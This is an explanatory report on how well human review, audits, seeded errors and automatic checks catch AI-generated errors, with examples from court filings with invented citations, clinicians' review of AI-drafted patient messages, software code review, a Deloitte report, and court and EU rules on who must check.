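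Finding an error does not guarantee a safe correction. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, gave clinical AI systems feedback after their first serious error in a case. A specific correction with reasons resolved 73.6% of the errors, compared with 24.8% for an instruction only to reconsider. But after 30.2% of the specific corrections, the system soon introduced a new potential safety problem. A corrected output therefore has to go through the checks again.

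### Sampling audits and seeded errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors escape its checks with a sampling audit, in which someone checks a random selection of approved outputs much more thoroughly than usual. It can't tell whether the checks work by counting the errors they catch, because that count leaves out the errors they miss. The audit also gives reviewers feedback that most jobs lack.

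Small audits can be falsely reassuring. The reviewer in the worked example approves 932 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. An audit of 100 of them would find about two errors on average, but has roughly a 10% chance of finding none. If a better model and a less alert reviewer let through only six errors, the chance of finding none is about half. As a rule of thumb, when an audit of n outputs finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as

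3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. A hundred clean outputs are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%, and it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. An organisation can get more from the same effort by auditing a larger share of the work where an error would do serious harm, as long as it reports the results for each group separately.

It is tempting to estimate escaped errors from how often two reviewers agree instead. If their misses are independent, the total number of errors is about

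errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

If two reviewers each find 30 of 50 errors and their misses are independent, they would have about 18 errors in common, and the formula correctly gives a total of 50. But if their misses correlate at 0.41, they have about 23 in common, and the formula gives only 39. Together they have found 37, so their manager would conclude that two errors had escaped when 13 had.

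Seeded errors avoid this problem because the organisation knows where they are. In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they spotted the weapon. This lets an airport measure each screener's catch rate in ordinary work and compare ways of organising that work, as in the airport study of breaks. The airport cannot use these results to work out how many real weapons get through, because real weapons may look different and most misses are never discovered.

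Seeded errors may also help reviewers find more real errors, as in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, because seeding makes errors seem less rare. If an employer adds 50 seeded errors to 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are wrong, the share of wrong outputs rises from 1% to 5.7%. Checking the 50 extra outputs at six minutes each would take five hours. If the reviewer caught 30 of the seeded errors, the employer would know only that the catch rate for such errors was probably between 46% and 73%.

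Results for each type of error are often more useful than the overall rate. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants caught or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards. But only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the medical record. A scanner could compare the wristband with the record every time. Participants also completed a median of one of the seven items in the required double check, which a manager would not have learned from the written procedure.

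Seeded errors can test an automatic checker too, as long as the test also includes sound outputs. In a small trial of this in July 2026, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct set of chemistry results and five altered versions. It found three of the five alterations at first, and the other two after Lavinda told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct results. Five alterations are too few to estimate a catch rate, but a checker that finds errors only after a hint is of little use when nobody knows there is an error.

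People who plant errors tend to choose ones they can imagine, so an organisation should keep adding real mistakes from its audits and complaints to the test. It also has to record every planted error and remove it after the check, or the test could put a wrong dose or an invented citation into use.

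## What has happened in law firms and courts?

Law is one of the few fields where outsiders can study errors that got through in real work. Anyone with a legal database can confirm in minutes whether a cited case exists, and a judge who penalises a lawyer for citing an invented one usually explains publicly how it got through. These explanations often show which step failed, but they are much less useful for estimating how often lawyers' checks fail.

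### The count of recorded cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. According to the legal software vendor Vaquill, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Some involve people who represented themselves, so not every case is a failure by a lawyer.

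In *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down*, eDiscovery Today (2025) reported that Charlotin's list had grown from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, an increase of nearly three a day. It has since grown by about five a day, with little change between the first half of 2026 and the months that followed. The rate depends partly on how quickly Charlotin finds and adds cases.

The list gives no error rate, because it leaves out the errors that nobody caught. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies the volume of work, the error rate and the chance of detection to get the number of errors that an institution observes. For court filings, this means adding one term to the formula for escaped errors:

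recorded cases = N × e × (1 − s) × r

N is now the number of AI-assisted filings, e is the share of drafts that contain an invention, and s is the share of those drafts that the lawyer catches. The new term, r, is the share of faulty filings that someone notices and a court describes in a decision. The table shows three hypothetical situations that would each produce 2,000 recorded cases if each case involved one faulty filing and 5% of drafts contained an invention.

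| AI-assisted filings | Caught before filing | Faulty filings | Share recorded | Faulty filings per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 90% | 2,000 | 100% | 5 |
| 4,000,000 | 90% | 20,000 | 10% | 5 |
| 4,000,000 | 99% | 2,000 | 100% | 0.5 |

The growth of the list is just as hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains it, because few cases from earlier years have turned up. But opposing lawyers may now look up citations they once took on trust, which would add new cases without uncovering old ones.

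*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the writer Markus Brinsa, reports that Stanford researchers have studied 127,518 civil complaints for signs of AI-assisted writing. Such work could help to estimate N, but it looks for AI use rather than errors. Scientific publishing has an estimate closer to an error rate. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

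### The head of the AI subcommittee

In January 2026 Richard Rollo, of the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. Five days after he filed it, the other side's lawyers pointed out invented quotations and legal claims in it. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described what followed in an order of 1 July (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026).

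Rollo's side replied within a day, acknowledging that it had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. It blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. It also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, it still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that fiduciaries usually have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. *Perconti* is about the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

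When the other side objected again, Rollo's side insisted that the authorities supported its arguments and complained that nobody had discussed the errors with it before telling the court. Will answered that there was nothing to negotiate. Under the court's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law. She wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate that duty to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program.

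According to Brinsa, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, the search tool he used to help draft and condense the arguments. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's training on AI ethics. Under a policy the firm had adopted in July 2025, an experienced lawyer had to check whatever the AI produced for mistakes and gaps. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

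On 13 November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances, and she treated the firm's safeguards as such. She also declined to order more training, because Rollo had already taken several courses and taught others in the firm.

The check failed at two points, first in the review before filing. Either the junior lawyer and the paralegal missed the errors, or their corrections never reached the final brief, which Will had asked about in July. Either way, Rollo could have caught the errors by opening the cited opinions. The firm's policy made an experienced lawyer responsible for that review, but nothing stopped him from filing without it.

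The second failure was the correction, which is harder to excuse because the other side had already found the error. Software that compared quotations with the opinions would have flagged the first brief. It would have passed the corrected one, because the edit removed the quotation marks and left an error that only a reader could find.

### A check that the lawyer thought had happened

State Farm's lawyers cited fake cases generated by AI while defending the insurer against a lawsuit by Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, who lost her home to foreclosure after a fire and unfinished repairs. In August 2026 her lawyers told the Los Angeles Superior Court that they could not find some of the cases in State Farm's motions. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, then confirmed that seven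 citations across eight filings were to cases that did not exist. She also found wrong case names, and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions.

Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for legal work. She told the court she had wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa looked at the product's current documentation, which describes a separate Cite Check function that confirms a case exists and is still good law, and a case search that uses a different database, CourtListener. Brinsa cautions that this does not establish which version or functions Robinson had.

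If Robinson's account is accurate, she knew that citations need checking, so a general lesson that AI invents cases would have taught her little. Training on that particular tool might have helped by showing her what it did automatically and what she had to start herself. A required step would have been more dependable. If the firm had required a saved citation-check report with every filing, she would have discovered that she didn't have one. An automatic look-up in a case database would have flagged all seven citations, whatever she believed.

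The second reviewer, lead trial lawyer Kenneth Katel, did not catch the errors either. He told the court that he had not known AI was used. He could still have had someone look up the citations, since lawyers made citation errors long before AI. A judge later imposed a $999.99 sanction, one cent below the amount at which California law requires notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

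### When the other side and the judge miss it too

Opposing lawyers found the errors in both of these cases, as they had in the Avianca case. They make good second reviewers because they work independently of the drafter and gain from exposing a mistake. But they don't always check the citations. In the Minnesota District Court's *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a lawyer with decades of experience filed AI-generated work without checking its citations, and blamed recent personal hardship. The opposing lawyer didn't check them either, because he thought he already had the winning argument.

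In a California case, neither the opposing lawyer nor the trial judge caught fake citations. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* describes how the lawyer for a Mr. Torres failed to verify the other side's citations, which harmed Torres's position. The case went to the Court of Appeal, but most trial rulings do not, so similar errors could stand unnoticed and never enter Charlotin's list.

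In other cases, the court was the first to find the errors. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot* (2026), staff in the judge's chambers at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found fake citations that a senior lawyer and a local co-counsel had missed. There were at least eight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

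Extra signatures add little if each person assumes that someone else has read the cases. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers representing one company had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authority. Five reviewers who checked independently and each missed 40% of errors would together miss only about 1%. Reviewers also need time. In a Delaware federal case, the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute. A magistrate judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules but fined only the colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

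The table gives a judgement of what would probably have stopped each failure. Nobody has tested these alternatives.

| Failure | More training | A required step | An automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollo filed without opening the opinions | Unlikely | Yes, if someone had to match each claim to the opinion | Yes for invented quotations, no for false descriptions |
| Rollo's side removed only the quotation marks | Unlikely | Yes, if someone had to mark the passage that supports each claim | No |
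| Robinson thought Irys had checked the citations | Possibly, if it covered that tool | Yes, if each filing needed a saved report | Yes |
| Torres's lawyer and the judge did not look up the cases | Possibly | Yes, if either had to look up every case | Yes |

### Do penalties change behaviour?

Courts have mostly responded by punishing individuals, and the penalties vary widely. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal court in Oregon struck the faulty briefs, permanently dismissed the claims because the client seemed to have taken part, and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. In New York, a judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such an award also gives opposing lawyers a reason to check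 citations.

In a review of Rule 11 decisions for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that the sanctions are inconsistent and have failed to deter lawyers. They did not deter the lawyer described in Marshall Dennehey's *AI Misuse in Legal Filings Leads to Second Sanction*, who was penalised twice. The second time, the court fined him $5,000 and ordered him to take more courses on AI and legal ethics, the remedy that Will considered redundant for Rollo. But the growing number of cases does not prove that sanctions have no effect. If lawyers' use of AI grew faster than the number of faulty filings, then a smaller share of AI-assisted filings were faulty.

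The smaller fines may also fail the earlier test of whether a check pays off for the reviewer. Suppose that 5% of AI drafts contain an invented case, that a look-up finds every one, and that the other side or the court notices 20% of those that get through. If the look-up costs the lawyer $300 in time that no client pays for, the expected penalty has to be at least

$300 ÷ (0.05 × 0.20) = $30,000

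Rollo's fine was a twelfth of that, though public embarrassment and the loss of a client can cost far more than a fine.

### What firms changed afterwards

Some firms have changed their procedures after an incident. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, describes a firm that filed a memorandum, prepared only with AI, that contained false quotations and mischaracterised cases. The firm now requires a PDF copy of the court's opinion for every quotation or parenthetical citation. This comes close to a system-level control, because an assistant can spot a missing PDF without judging the legal argument. It would become a system-level control if the firm refused to file until every PDF was present.

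Requiring lawyers to attach a PDF of each opinion they cite exposes invented cases only if the PDFs come from a reliable source. When the court in the Avianca case demanded copies of the invented decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated, according to Charlotin's entry on the case. A firm should therefore take each opinion from a court or a legal database. A lawyer can still attach a genuine opinion and describe it wrongly. Having someone highlight the supporting passage in the PDF would help, because that person would have to look for it.

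Other responses are vaguer or aim at individuals. Katel told the court that his firm had updated its AI policy but gave no details. In the *Lifetime Well* case, the firm dismissed the junior lawyer, which does not stop another draft from going unchecked. The judge ordered the lawyers to send their updated AI policies to local legal organisations as a warning to others.

In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent dispute before Judge Choe-Groves, the plaintiff's lawyer found errors from his own use of AI in a brief he had already filed, and limited the damage by disclosing them himself. The judge asked him to explain himself but did not sanction him. Such leniency gives lawyers a reason to keep checking their work after they file.

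None of these accounts includes results, such as how many false citations a new procedure stopped. A firm could find out by logging every citation it corrects at the PDF stage and auditing a random sample of its filed briefs. Outsiders could also audit the briefs, because most court filings are public.

### Training that fails, or trained people who skip the check

These cases prove that training and a written policy are not enough to keep every error from reaching a court. But the record contains only failures, so it cannot show that training never works, even though the most thoroughly trained person in it made one of the most basic mistakes. If another lawyer at Rollo's firm remembered the training, looked up a citation and deleted it, no court would have heard of it.

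Even if most of the lawyers whom courts caught had taken a course, training could still be working. Suppose that 80% of the lawyers who use AI have had training, and that they make up 60% of those caught. The chance of being caught, relative to the average lawyer, is then

trained: 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75

untrained: 40% ÷ 20% = 2

In this example, a trained lawyer is about 62% less likely to be caught than an untrained one, even though most of the lawyers caught are trained. The real percentages are unknown, and lawyers who choose to take a course may already be more careful.

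How each error happened is better evidence than the number of cases. Rollo and Robinson both filed without opening the cited opinions, one because he had delegated the check and the other because she thought the software had done it. Knowing more about how AI fails would have helped only if it had made them look. This favours a required check over another training course, at least for citations, where checking is quick and a skipped check is easy to spot. It is much weaker evidence about work in which the reviewer does look and still cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

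## What has happened in hospitals, software teams and consultancies?

Most of the lawyers in those cases never opened the sources they cited. Doctors normally read AI-drafted replies before sending them to patients, so hospitals give a better idea of how many errors reading catches. Software teams also record every change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it.

These workplaces provide several kinds of evidence. A realistic simulation with planted errors can measure the share of errors caught, but the work isn't real. A field measurement covers real work, but usually nobody knows how many errors it contained. Surveys record what people believe about their own checking. A single incident can show how an error got through, but not how often that happens.

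### Replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and some hospitals use a language model to draft the reply. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a realistic simulation of how doctors check these drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors.

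On average, the doctors failed to correct 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in every case, so no single difficult error explains the result. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

These figures count errors left in the final replies, even if the doctor had edited the draft. A doctor could have reworded a draft to make it warmer and left a wrong fact in it. The catch rate in a real clinic could be higher, because doctors may take more care when a patient will act on the reply. It could also be lower, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

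In live use, clinicians can also ignore the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in a Dutch-speaking setting. They started from the AI draft for 529 messages (58%) and from a blank page for the rest. Only 227 of the 529 replies kept more than 10% of the draft's text, so about three-quarters of all the messages contained little or no AI-written text.

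One patient in that study had recovered from norovirus and was about to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting out the three weeks that the virus can remain in the stool. The clinician saw which test the patient was having, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what would happen if the result was high. The draft contained no obvious mistake for a careful reader to spot, and the clinician was able to improve it because they knew about the patient.

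*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports similar habits at other hospitals. In live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

Doctors' heavy editing of drafts is consistent with their missing two-thirds of planted errors. An edit shows that the draft differed from what the doctor wanted to write, but not that the doctor compared it with the patient's record. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma: drafts that need a lot of editing don't save the time they were meant to, while poor drafts sent unedited put patients at risk.

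NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply takes a little under five minutes. A doctor loses that saving by spending more than 20 seconds looking up something in the record that they would not otherwise have checked. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings across the live pilots, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

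### Notes about a visit

Doctors may be better at catching errors in notes about patients they have just seen. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors who check their own dictation can compare it with their memory of what they said, which doesn't depend on the software. Most notes contained errors before review, which also gave them reason to stay alert.

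In simulations described in the review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. For a 15-minute appointment, that would add almost a third to the time spent on the patient. Omissions may be particularly difficult to find, according to the review.

In a small simulation reported in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes with and without drafts from an AI system called Y-KNOT-EDN. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

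The omissions look less alarming because the six doctors left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases when they wrote the notes by hand, which suggests that many of the items were unimportant. A hospital that audits only AI-drafted notes could easily blame the AI for gaps that were there before. One invented treatment is far too little evidence to estimate how often doctors catch such errors, or to show that experience helps them do so.

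These measurements end when the doctor sends the message or finishes the note, but the MASAI trial of breast screening also counted the cancers that were found afterwards.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Developers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The developers used Cursor at first and later mainly Anthropic's Claude Code.

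| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | – | 3.1 times as high |
| Number of reviewers | – | 1.5 times as high |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests without human review rose faster than the percentage did. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, about 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310, of which about 99 had none, a ninefold rise. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. People were reviewing more code than before, but AI tools had increased the amount of code much faster.

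Even so, developers did not later revert (undo) a larger share of changes. Nor were authors more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much.

It could also mean that reverts are a poor measure of errors. Someone has to notice a problem and decide to undo the change, so a subtle bug or code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. Even with a stable revert rate, more output means more failures. For a developer with typical AI use in April 2026, output was 1.8 times as high as before and the number of reverts was 1.4 times as high.

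Figures from a vendor are much worse. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes 2026 data on 22,000 developers, in which the median time in review rose by 441% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. The two sources do not necessarily conflict, because incidents can rise without reverts rising. But Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams and has a commercial interest in the problem, while He and colleagues set out their methods and kept the company out of the analysis. They found that AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

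The loss of human review may come mainly from developers who submit a lot of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review in public AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 80% of changes without traces of AI use were reviewed, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each change. The review rate fell below 30% for accounts with very high output, whether or not they showed signs of AI use.

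The quality of the code also depends on which AI tool wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged code changes by five commercial coding agents and by people for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A team's experience with one agent is therefore a poor guide to how carefully it should check another.

### What reviewers report

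*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from July and August 2026 that drew 2,590 responses at a large multinational software company. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% of those who answered said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. Code review also left 56% feeling more drained than before. The response rate was only 9%, and overloaded reviewers may have been the most eager to answer.

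The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. One described code authors who "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's code less rigorously, but now have to treat every change as if an intern had written it. A third described an AI fix that solved the original problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging the fix.

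AI reviewers had not solved the problem. Most users said that AI made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This is probably because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI.

### Tests and small changes compared with reading

Software teams can rely less on people reading the code if they test every change automatically and keep changes small. In a large survey by DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, teams that used more AI tended to have less stable software (Google Cloud, 2025). DORA argues that a rising volume of changes leads to instability unless teams have strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. The survey shows an association, and teams with good tests probably differ from others in many ways.

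*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a computer simulation of software delivery. Of the practices it modelled, only keeping changes small and having strong automated tests reduced the failures that AI added. Checks by AI agents did not make up for the extra failures from AI-written code. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than measurements from real teams.

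The simulation also led to the advice that reviewers should have plenty of spare capacity. A standard formula for a simple queue, in which work arrives at random, explains why:

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of reviewers' available time spent on reviews. When u is 45%, a change waits about 0.8 times as long as a review takes. If the load doubles and u reaches 90%, the wait is nine times as long as a review. A team in that position will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up by having more work bypass its human reviewers.

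A team at Bloomberg instead limited the number and size of AI-generated changes. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI tool that submitted 39 small improvements, two-thirds of which corrected violations of style and quality rules. A team member started the tool by hand for each one, which kept the number manageable, and most of the improvements needed only a brief review. The team later raised its size limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. Because this check is built into the workflow, reviewers don't need the courage to reject a colleague's very large change. However, the field case was small, the tasks were easy, and there was no comparison team that relied on reading alone.

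### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the country uses to penalise people on welfare payments who miss their obligations. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the false references and alerted the media. The department forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte and demanded an answer the same day.

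The report had passed several internal checks. Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter of 2 September that everyone on the team had been trained to use AI responsibly, including the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials. Staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and corrected some errors but missed others. DEWR had also assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code.

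But the false citations came from a more routine task. At the end of the project, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. In its letter, Deloitte said the department had consented to the code analysis, but did not mention consent to these final edits. People may think formatting is too trivial to check, but a language model can invent a source while formatting a footnote.

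On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Her statement is hard to reconcile with the September letter, unless staff did some review but not the one Deloitte's procedures required. Better training might help reviewers who looked and missed the errors, but it would do little if staff skipped a required step.

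An automatic check could have helped in either case. The team had given the AI a complete list of sources, so a program could have flagged every citation that was not on the list. That would have worked only if the list was correct.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The refund doesn't cover the work of the academic who did the checking for free.

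### Why a control for code may not work for a patient message

The three settings differ in how cheaply someone can test an output, how soon an error shows and who pays for it.

| Output | Cost of testing | When an error shows | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Low once the team has written tests | Often within minutes, though subtle bugs can take months | The team that repairs it, and its users |
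| Patient message | High, because someone has to consult the record | When the patient's health suffers, or never | Mainly the patient |
| Consultancy report | Low for citations, high for conclusions | When an outsider checks it | The client and the people its decisions affect |

Early discovery can make up for a fairly low catch rate. If an undiscovered error does about the same harm each day, then

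total harm = escaped errors × harm per day × days until discovery

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each of the 20 that escape costs $500 a day. If the team discovers them after one day, they cost $10,000. If discovery takes 30 days, they cost $300,000, and reviewers would have to catch about 98.7% of the errors to keep the cost at $10,000. Software teams can shorten the delay by releasing a change to a few users first and reversing it if something breaks. Doctors can't try a message on a few people first when it is meant for one patient, and they can't reverse a wrong dose that the patient has already taken.

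A team also writes a software test once, and a computer can repeat it after every change. But each patient's question is new, and the right answer may depend on a kidney problem that neither the question nor the draft reply mentions. A program can compare the drugs and doses in the draft with the patient's record, but it can't easily detect that the doctor should have asked the patient to come in.

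A limit on length would not help much either. It works for code because a reviewer can follow a small change more easily, but a reply to a patient is usually short already, and the difficult part is checking it against a long medical record. Replacing the human reader with an AI reviewer would also be riskier than in software, where there are usually tests that can catch some of what the AI misses.

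Hospitals could still borrow the idea of checking more before a draft reaches a reviewer. The software could place the relevant test results and prescriptions beside each claim, and withhold any draft that conflicts with a recorded allergy. Doctors need time to open the record and check everything else, and they won't have it if the hospital has already used the 20 seconds saved per message to increase their caseload.

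## Should rules put the duty on the reviewer or on the organisation?

A hospital decides how many AI-drafted replies a doctor has to check in a day, but the doctor is the easiest person to blame when a reply goes out with an error. A rule against errors that get past review can put the duty on the person who checks, the employer who organises the checking, or the company that built the AI system. American courts have mostly put it on whoever signs a court filing, while the European Union's AI Act puts it mainly on organisations.

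### Court rules for the person who signs

On 20 November 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule for filings prepared with AI. From 1 January 2027, lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. They must also confirm that the cited decisions support the argument, according to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian report based partly on Reuters. Richard Rollo's corrected brief in Delaware would have failed the second requirement because it still cited a real decision for an idea it did not contain.

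The court can respond to a violation by disregarding the argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing a fine. It can sanction the lawyer who signed, the client, or both. A client may therefore have an argument disregarded because the lawyer didn't do a check that only the lawyer could have done.

Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. When the court proposed the rule in September, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, said the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings from people who had not checked them, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. Both sides accept that the duty existed and disagree mainly about whether requiring a certificate makes people check.

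The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's signature rule so that, from 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI. Courts can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

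Signers vouch for the grounds of their document only "to the best of" their knowledge and belief, but the new clause on authorities is stricter because it has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague's citation would still have made a false representation if the case did not exist, although a judge could consider that honesty when choosing a sanction.

Signers in Florida promise a result and can choose how to achieve it, such as by using an automatic look-up, but the Tenth Circuit requires a human check.

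Other courts divide the duty differently. A federal judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. Each signer may certify that "the filer or another human" reviewed the AI's text, so five people could sign in good faith, each relying on another to have done the review. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification by "a person responsible for the document", which makes it harder for people to rely on each other in this way.

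New York's rule also requires people who use AI for a filing to understand its capabilities and limitations, as well as ensure that the filing is accurate, as Black (2026) explains in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*. That extra duty addresses the mistake of State Farm's lawyer, who thought her AI tool had checked the citations, but it would do little for Rollo, who taught others about AI.

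### The AI Act's duties for organisations

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to both. Its original version, which took effect in February 2025, required them to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, weakened this requirement on 27 July 2026.

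Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls this a binding "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort, not to achieve a result. Employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The short text that Puppart and Aru tested did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but an employer could probably comply by giving staff a similar one, without checking whether it worked.

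Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, cover only high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal, since a warning about AI errors reduced over-reliance in Vicente and Matute's experiments but left most of it in place. Article 14 is much more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring separate confirmation addresses a weakness of hospital double checks, in which two nurses often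 go through the details together.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. "Support" could include enough time to check, but the article sets no limit on workload.

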